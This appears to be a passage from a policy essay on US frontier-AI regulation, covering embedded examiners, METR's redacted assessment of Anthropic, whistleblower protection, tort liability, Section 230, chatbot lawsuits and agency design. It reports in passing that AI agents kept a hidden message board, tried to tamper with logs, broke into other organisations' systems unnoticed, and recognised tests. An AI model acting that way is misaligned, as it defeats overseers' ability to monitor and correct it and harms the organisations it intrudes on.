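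*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on the federal staff who oversee large banks and nuclear plants and the Pentagon employees who work in weapons factories. Such examiners see decisions as the company makes them, so they would have had a better chance than a yearly auditor of noticing the agents' message board at OpenAI. They can still fail to get problems fixed in time. Federal Reserve examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not force the bank to correct them quickly enough.

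Congress could remove the worst of the conflict of interest without creating a large federal inspectorate. The Under Secretary could assign a licensed assessor to each developer and pay the assessors from fees charged to all developers, as in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, so the fee system would not be entirely new.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

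A strict and independent assessor is of limited use to the public if the company being assessed can remove the evidence from the report. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that an evaluator can learn a lot at a company's invitation, though little of it may reach readers.

METR's evaluators carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, and their combined time came to roughly that of 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The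 estimate was highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

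Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because details of how a company uses AI to improve AI would be valuable to its competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of development has good reason not to want them to spread. No law required Anthropic to give METR access, and most of its competitors had not arranged a published assessment of this kind.

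The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic acknowledged the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

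Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models.

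The FRONTIER Act would show more to the government but not necessarily to the public, since companies could still redact trade secrets and security information. A developer that redacted a publication would have to explain why and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The attorney general could challenge an excessive redaction in a licensed assessor's report, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The July text is unclear about the yearly compliance audit, because another clause would give the Under Secretary only the redacted version. The sponsors should correct this, because a regulator that sees no more than the public cannot judge whether a company has redacted honestly.

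METR also depends on companies for access. It charged nothing, but a developer that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back. With a legal right of access, an evaluator would risk much less by writing a critical report.

### When the model recognises the test

When a model identifies a task as a possible test, that is a fairly small problem for CAISI's work and the June order's reviews, because they largely measure abilities. It is a bigger problem for an assessor who must decide whether the developer's precautions will keep the model under control in ordinary work.

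Records of real use are better evidence for that purpose. An assessor who read 3,000 randomly chosen records of staff using the model and found no violations could be fairly confident that the violation rate was below one in a thousand. Internal use is the best place to start, because reviewing it raises fewer privacy problems than reviewing customers' conversations. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors access to records, systems and staff, and its duties expressly cover internal use.

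Records can also be unreliable, since some of the OpenAI agents tried to tamper with logs in July. The developer would therefore have to store copies where its models could not alter them. A compliance auditor could check this quite easily without judging the model's intentions.

### OpenAI's dismissals and the protection of staff

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its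 own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

A developer has good reasons to control who sends what to outsiders, since a careless message could reveal a training method or a security weakness. An employee may also break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right, because OpenAI's investigation is private.

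The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if the dismissals were proper, an engineer who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with an evaluator will probably consult a lawyer before answering the next evaluator's question. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on about 15 staff interviews, and such interviews are much less useful if the staff are afraid.

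Federal securities law protects employees who report fraud against investors, but no federal statute specifically protects someone who reports a dangerous AI model. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid retaliation for such reports, but Congress has not passed it. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to state or federal officials, or to people inside the company with authority to act. It would probably not protect a report to an outside group such as METR.

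The June draft of the federal bill included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. ARI objected that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July text does let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. But this channel covers only incidents, not violations such as a falsified risk assessment, and the Under Secretary does not have to review reports from the public. The text also does not stop a company from firing an employee it identifies as the source of a report.

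A statute could protect disclosures to the Under Secretary, the licensed assessor and any evaluator the developer has given access, while still letting the company punish someone who posts its weights online. An employee in Korbak's position would then know in advance which disclosures were protected.

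## Liability after harm

Hawley doubted that officials would read and act on reports to regulators. In May 2023 he proposed that Congress instead let anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible, which would not require a regulator. Victims could also sue together in class actions. He thought the threat of being sued would be enough to change companies' behaviour, and in Hendrix's transcript he asks how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim.

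A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. It usually knows better than any official which precautions would work, so nobody has to write a technical standard in advance. Lawsuits also uncover information, because a court can order a company to hand over emails and test results that it would never publish. The main disadvantage of liability is that litigation is slow. When Marcus raised this objection, Hawley asked whether litigation would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. So far the courts have been quicker than Congress, since they have begun to hear cases.

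### What an injured person must prove

Altman told Hawley he assumed that people could already sue OpenAI, and he was largely right. Tort law, the law of injuries made mostly by states, applies to AI companies as it does to others. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an example from October 2026, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. The legal standard determines what parents in this position have to prove.

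| Standard | What the parents must prove | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed the patient a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused her death | The company took sensible precautions |
| Product liability | ChatGPT had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused her death | The court finds no defect, or treats ChatGPT as a service |
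| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused her death through the danger that makes it abnormal | The court regards running a chatbot as an ordinary activity |

In a negligence case, courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If a $2 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 10 percent to 5 percent, it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, and a company that leaves it out has probably been careless. This comparison is difficult for the parents because they need to know what OpenAI did and what else it could have done.

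Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. Courts usually ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A chatbot that refused to write the schedule and told the patient to see her doctor would be an obvious safer design.

Strict liability for dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a blasting company whose rubble hits a passer-by and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. His argument is stronger for training a frontier model, which few companies do, than for using one to answer medical questions, because courts seldom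 call an everyday activity abnormally dangerous.

Under all three standards the parents would still have to show that their daughter followed the schedule and would otherwise have lived.

### Section 230 and generated content

A company may first argue that Section 230 blocks the claim. That law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. At the May hearing, Graham compared such a service to a billboard company. He said that a person he slandered on a billboard could sue him, but Congress had decided that nobody could sue the company. He then described a mother who complained three times to the company behind an app that bullies were using to torment her child. The company ignored her, the child killed herself, and the mother could not sue.

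Marcus answered that there was "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". A social network reproduces what the bully wrote, whereas a chatbot composes its own sentences. The statute supports him because it does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also said in 2023 that it did not cover generative AI.

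Graham asked Altman whether OpenAI claimed protection under Section 230. Altman said it did not, and that Section 230 was not the right framework. When Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its tool harmed him, Altman began to say that the question was outside his expertise. But in November 2025, according to NBC News, OpenAI argued that Section 230 barred a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

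Marcus's distinction is sound when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction. It is less clear when a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper's false accusation, because the model supplied the wording but not the accusation. If a user types a libel and asks the chatbot only to fix the grammar, nearly all the content is the user's.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried to settle the matter with the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), which they introduced on 14 June. It would have removed Section 230 immunity from civil claims and state criminal charges when the underlying conduct involved the use or provision of generative AI. The bill would not have created a new right to sue, so the Raine family would still have had to prove negligence or a defect, but OpenAI could not have used Section 230 as a defense.

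The word "involved" made the bill much broader than Marcus's distinction. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected in *AI Bill Fails Unanimous Consent Vote in Senate* (2023) that the bill would create liability for autocorrect, grammar tools and photo editing. The group had an interest in the outcome, but its reading is plausible, because a social network that offered a grammar tool might have lost its immunity for a libel that a user wrote, even if the tool had only corrected the grammar. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, joined industry groups in a letter against the bill, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). A narrower text could have removed the immunity only for words or images that the company's own model produced.

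On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported. The technology blog Techdirt welcomed the result in *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* but was surprised that it came from Cruz. The bill never got a recorded vote.

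The senators' September framework went further and proposed a private right of action, which would let injured people sue without waiting for an agency. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) quotes the framework as covering models that "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms". The first two categories would have helped people whom state law protects poorly. The third is nearly circular, because a cognizable harm is one for which the law already provides a remedy. The framework also did not say whether victims would have to prove carelessness, which is the most important choice in any liability law.

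Courts have meanwhile weakened Section 230 without any action by Congress. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that eventually wins under Section 230 may therefore have to pay for much more of the litigation first. Techdirt considers this a disaster because small websites rely on early dismissal to protect them from baseless suits. Legal fees are a much smaller problem for a large AI developer.

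### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent case in October 2024, suing Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Conway accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

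In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the companies and Character.AI's two founders agreed to settle it and four others, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, CNN). The court filings did not disclose the terms and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a verdict, but it produces no ruling for other courts to follow and no evidence for other parents to read.

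OpenAI faces many more claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits, including the Raine case, so that the parties could share evidence and argue common legal questions once. According to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

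OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Even if the court agrees, the plaintiffs may still win by proving negligence. A California judge had ruled that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*).

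A criminal user also complicates the claims in the Florida suits. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is a good defence if ChatGPT only supplied ordinary facts, because a request for them need not reveal the user's purpose, just as a model cannot recognise a phishing email from its text, but it is a poor defence if the chatbot encouraged him, as one of the suits alleges.

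Another case involves harm to an outsider rather than a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The family's suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to stop the suit (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Reputation and customer choice could not have protected Adams because she was not the one using ChatGPT.

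State officials can sue as well. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Iowa added a count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, so a court may have to decide whether a developer can be liable for what a model does before release.

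### When the company cannot pay

All these defendants could pay a large judgment, but a company can cause far more harm than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The firm can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected payment is $10 million a year, or 1 percent of the expected harm.

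A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be well worth its cost to society, but the firm would lose $90 million by buying it. That figure assumes that the victims always win. If they could prove negligence only half the time, the firm's expected payment would fall to $5 million, which is one reason Weil prefers strict liability.

The gap depends heavily on the firm's size. A firm worth $500 billion would expect to pay $500 million and would buy the safeguard. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to small companies, which most regulatory proposals would exempt.

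Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for the risk before any harm occurred. If the firm had to insure the whole trillion dollars, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. If the insurer could see that the safeguard worked, it would stop charging for the risk, and the firm would save $900 million after paying for the safeguard.

No insurer could sell that policy, because reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024 to cover every kind of risk. If the law required $50 billion of coverage instead, the premium would be $50 million. With the firm's own $10 million, its expected cost would be $60 million, or 6 percent of the expected harm, and the firm would still not buy the safeguard.

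Nuclear power has posed risks too large to insure fully since the 1950s. American reactor operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at around that level. The same amount would cover 1.6 percent of a trillion-dollar harm caused by AI. Insurers would also have trouble setting a premium for AI developers, because nobody can tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 one when the accident has never happened. Some American insurers have started excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. Partial insurance would still have some value, because an insurer with $50 billion at stake would want to inspect the developer's security.

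Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents to charge a company for a catastrophe that it risked but did not cause. Courts add these damages to the victim's compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness.

In the example, the firm could not pay $990 billion of the trillion, which is $990 million a year in expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in its models also creates a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that costs its victims $50 million. To recover $990 million a year on average, courts would have to add $9.9 billion in punitive damages to each such accident. The firm's expected payments would then be:

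- **Smaller accidents:** one-tenth of $9.95 billion, or $995 million
- **Catastrophe:** one-thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million

The total of $1.005 billion equals the expected harm from both kinds of accident, so the firm would now buy the $100 million safeguard. But the method works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a small accident were 1 in 100, the punitive damages would have to be $99 billion, which the firm could not pay either. Weil therefore combines the idea with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice from Harvard (2026) for one of his talks. California does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so its law would also have to change.

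Present law is far from this. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in the example the ratio is 198 to one. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, Weil concedes that his prescriptions are "much more controversial" than his account of existing law. He thinks most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political feasibility. But a jury would also have to use evidence on which experts disagree to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not occur.

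Another objection is that companies might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger alone. If a $20 million fix stopped the smaller accidents but not the catastrophe, the firm would save a net $975 million and then have almost no reason to buy the safeguard against the catastrophe. Weil accepts this problem and replies that damages should be highest for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A developer would pay far more if its model escaped from a test than if it gave bad tax advice. This principle is sensible, but courts would have to know how closely the smaller accidents and the catastrophe are connected.

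Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until Congress creates proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability "directly addresses the core policy problem", which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He is right about the problem, and liability does not require officials to choose each precaution. For catastrophic risk, though, his solution needs someone to calculate the damages, which requires much the same knowledge as writing a safety standard.

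### Which harms suit a lawsuit

Liability works well when the victim is identifiable, the cause is traceable and the company is solvent. The epilepsy case may meet all three conditions, since there would be a record of the conversation and OpenAI can pay. Defamation by a chatbot usually does too.

The break-in at Hugging Face also meets them, even though the models were still in testing. Liability therefore covers a harm that use-based rules miss, but only if the victim finds out. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until the company told them. The law on who is responsible is also unsettled. In August 2026 the same western appeal court held that, under the federal hacking statute, a person does the "accessing", not an AI agent. Techdirt points out that deciding which person is the difficult part.

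Lawsuits are much less useful when each victim loses little or has no defendant within a court's reach. Someone who loses $80 to a phishing email will not hire a lawyer, and probably cannot discover which model wrote it. A class action can combine small losses, but only if one company caused them. Voters misled by an anonymous deepfake have no realistic claim. If a terrorist uses an open-weight model from abroad, American victims may find no defendant whose assets a court can reach.

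An epidemic started with a model's help would meet almost none of the conditions for liability to work. The attacker would be the main cause, it might be impossible to show how much the model contributed, and no company could compensate a million families. Fear of bankruptcy would still give a developer some reason to be careful, but its shareholders would lose no more in a bankruptcy after a million deaths than in one after a thousand.

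### Federal bills since 2025

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI nationwide and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would define AI systems as products, which would end the argument OpenAI is making in Florida.

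Under the bill, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The deployer could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is sensible for a small company that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model, because the victim would normally recover from the developer. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict. It was still in committee in August 2026, and will lapse in January, when Durbin retires.

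Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed broader liability in her Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial and reputational harm and psychological anguish. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to show that a better one existed. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, the victim could collect the full damages from either. The draft would also repeal Section 230 entirely after two years, which would affect every website that hosts comments and goes far beyond what Marcus's distinction would justify.

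Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed less liability in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from many suits over mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish the tools' specifications and known limits. Giving developers this protection in exchange for disclosure makes some sense where a trained professional checks the output, but it would not suit a chatbot for teenagers.

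On 30 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, several senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties could deter executives who would stay rich even if their company went bankrupt. But prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving what a particular person knew. That is hard when about 1,200 AI agents spend a week doing something that nobody at the company has noticed.

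## Who would enforce the rules, and what states could still do

Courts act only when somebody brings a case, but tests, audits and licences need officials to write detailed rules, read what companies submit and punish those that disobey. In 2023 members of Congress disagreed over whether a new agency should do this work. By 2026 they were also arguing over how much the states could still do once Congress acted.

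### The agency designs of 2023

Altman and Marcus both asked for an agency at the May hearing, and Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch of Vermont supported the idea, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The witnesses mainly argued that an agency's experts could change a rule as the technology changed, while Congress would need to pass another law. Agencies are faster than Congress, but Thierer's examples from the FCC show that they can be slow too.

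Two days later Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and Welch reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. It would have created a commission to regulate technology companies to protect competition, consumers and the public interest. Bennet had written the bill with social media in mind, and for the 2023 version he widened its definition of a platform to include companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms. The commission could have set extra duties for the most important platforms, including audits of their algorithms.

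In July Graham and Warren proposed a Digital Consumer Protection Commission, which would have licensed the largest platforms and could have revoked a licence for repeated and serious lawbreaking. The bill was closer than Bennet's to what Graham had wanted in May, but it defined those platforms by size. Google and Meta would therefore have needed a licence in 2023, while OpenAI probably would not have.

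Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for an AI agency in January 2023 but thought Congress did not yet know enough to design one. In June, he introduced the National AI Commission Act with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat. The bill would have created a commission to study the subject and recommend which regulators should do what.

| Design | Powers | Members and staff | Independence |
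|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet and Welch | Write rules for digital platforms, with more for the most important | Five commissioners, advised by a council of 18 experts | No more than three commissioners from one party |
| Warren and Graham | Write rules, sue, and license the largest platforms | Five commissioners and a licensing office | No more than three commissioners from one party |
| Lieu, Buck and Eshoo | Recommend only | 20 temporary members | Each party chooses half |
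| IBM's proposal | Whatever existing laws allow, plus any powers Congress adds | Existing regulators, with more money | Varies by regulator |

None of the three bills passed. Lieu's would have been the easiest to reverse if it proved a mistake, which Collingridge would have counted in its favour, but it would have delayed any binding rule until its commission had reported and Congress had acted on the report. The commissions proposed in the other two bills would have had real powers, but those powers were designed for regulating online platforms. Staff who knew about online advertising and app stores would not have been able to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, so the commissions would have had to hire other people to do it.

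To protect a commission from the White House, the sponsors of both platform bills relied on the traditional rule that its members serve fixed terms and a president may dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC without accusing them of either. Six months later the Supreme Court let him keep one of them out of office while it considered her case. A president could therefore change a commission's membership well before any final ruling on whether he was allowed to.

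### What a new agency could do that the FTC cannot

The FTC can already demand information from companies, as it did when it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It can also do so for a study, even if it suspects no wrongdoing. A new agency would therefore add less power to gather information than its supporters sometimes assume.

A new agency would add more on prevention. The FTC cannot require a developer to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model. It must usually show that a company deceived or injured consumers, a standard poorly suited to a model that breaks into another company's servers during training. The FTC is also unusually slow to write rules on unfair practices, because it must ordinarily show that a practice is widespread and offer hearings at which companies can dispute the facts. Congress could let a new agency use the standard procedure, in which officials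 publish a draft, take written comments and issue the final rule. It could also give these powers to the FTC, as Wyden's bill would have done for automated decisions. IBM's case for relying on existing regulators is strong for hiring or lending, where they know the industry. The case is weak for dangerous abilities in an unreleased model, because no civilian regulator was responsible for overseeing those in 2023.

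### The Loper Bright decision

In June 2024 the Supreme Court made it riskier for any agency to rely on a vague statute. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* the court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

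The case concerned a federal statute that let a fisheries agency place observers on boats but did not specify who would pay for them in the herring fleet. The agency decided that boat owners would pay up to about $710 a day. Lower courts had upheld this decision by deferring to the agency, and the Supreme Court told them to reconsider the case without deferring.

An AI law could easily leave a similar gap. Congress might let an agency place examiners inside frontier developers without mentioning the examiners' salaries. If the agency then billed the developers, a court would decide whether the statute allowed it, and the agency's opinion would carry little weight. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan gave AI as an example of a subject on which Congress was bound to leave gaps because it could not foresee what would happen.

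The decision still allows Congress to give an agency discretion, provided the statute does so clearly. The FRONTIER Act is fairly clear on this point. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, officials would have 180 days to write three sets of rules that the bill names: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors, and criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially changed a model or its framework. A company could challenge the content of those rules but would struggle to argue that Congress had not authorised them. The phrase "loss of control" is more open to challenge because the bill does not define it, and a judge could reject the Under Secretary's reading.

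Bennet's broad mandate would have been more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially since the court had also held in 2022 that agencies need clear authority for decisions of great economic importance. A commission that cited a general duty to protect the public as its authority to license frontier models would probably have lost. *Loper Bright* creates at least as much difficulty for IBM's approach, because existing regulators have to apply statutes from 1914 or 1964 to AI, whereas a new agency would start with a statute that Congress had written for AI.

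### The offices proposed in 2026

By 2026 the most detailed federal bills gave oversight to the Commerce Department. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have run the system of audits and reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives CAISI's existing appropriation as $15 million a year, about a fifth of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations. The draft authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows. That is less than seven times the existing appropriation, though the office called it an order of magnitude more, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

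CAISI's new authority would have ended after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. An expert considering leaving a well-paid job at a developer might reasonably have wanted a longer commitment. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

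In July, the FRONTIER Act moved the regulatory work from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and Trahan's November revision kept it in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, whereas the president nominates and the Senate confirms most of the department's under secretaries. Senators would therefore have less control over the person regulating frontier AI than over the one who runs export controls.

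If the Commerce Department regulated AI, it would oversee an industry that it also promotes. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles, and critics believed that its enthusiasm for nuclear power had weakened its safety work. Largely for that reason, Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI security office in Commerce could face similar pressure from a secretary who wanted to announce record exports. But putting the office in an existing department has practical advantages. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testers and agreements with developers, and the department has lawyers, secure buildings and a budget process.

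The Sanders–Casar bill would instead create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in November 2026. A Cabinet department would have more prestige and money than an office in the Commerce Department, but it would be no more independent, since the president can dismiss its head at any time. It would also take a while to build, and there are few existing agencies to combine into it. The Department of Homeland Security, the last new Cabinet department, opened in 2003 by combining 22 agencies and spent years making them work together.

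Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her preference matters more than most because she is likely to chair the committee from January 2027.

### The dispute over a Senate committee

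Senate Democrats spent the weeks after the November election arguing over who in the Senate should handle AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had already asked both parties' leaders for a bipartisan select committee, which the Senate creates to handle a single subject. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego) gives the immediate reason as the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that companies were rushing to build AI that improves itself. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, made a similar request in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to lead the new majority. Hickenlooper complained that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and asked for a plan on the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

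Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers, more active oversight by existing committees, and bills to require independent evaluation of leading developers and make them liable for harm, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). On 1 December, Democrats elected Schumer majority leader over Van Hollen, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

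A select committee on AI would not enforce rules, and its usefulness would depend on whether it could write bills. The Senate's intelligence committee, set up in 1976, can send legislation to the full Senate. The House's select committee on China, set up in 2023, can investigate and recommend but must leave legislation to other committees. An AI committee with the same limits might repeat Schumer's Insight Forums, which educated senators but produced no law. Letting it write bills would take work from the Commerce and Judiciary committees, whose members would probably resist.

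Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected to the closed forums in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they called the secrecy a consequential mistake and cited exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The result shows interest in the subject but doesn't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about pathogens.

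### Floors and ceilings

Whichever federal office enforces a law, Congress must also decide what happens to state laws on the same subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law, and Congress can also preempt state laws that do not conflict. A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from requiring more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one.

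Suppose federal law requires a yearly safety audit by an auditor the developer chooses. A state wants an audit every six months by an auditor it assigns, as in the Gujarat experiment. Each audit costs $3 million. If a weakness appears at a random time and the next audit is sure to find it, the weakness goes undiscovered for an average of six months with yearly audits and three months with half-yearly audits.

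- **Under a floor,** the developer obeys the state's rule. If the federal agency accepts the state's audits, the developer pays $6 million a year instead of $3 million. If the federal agency insists on an auditor with a federal licence and the state assigns someone else, the developer pays for three audits, or $9 million.
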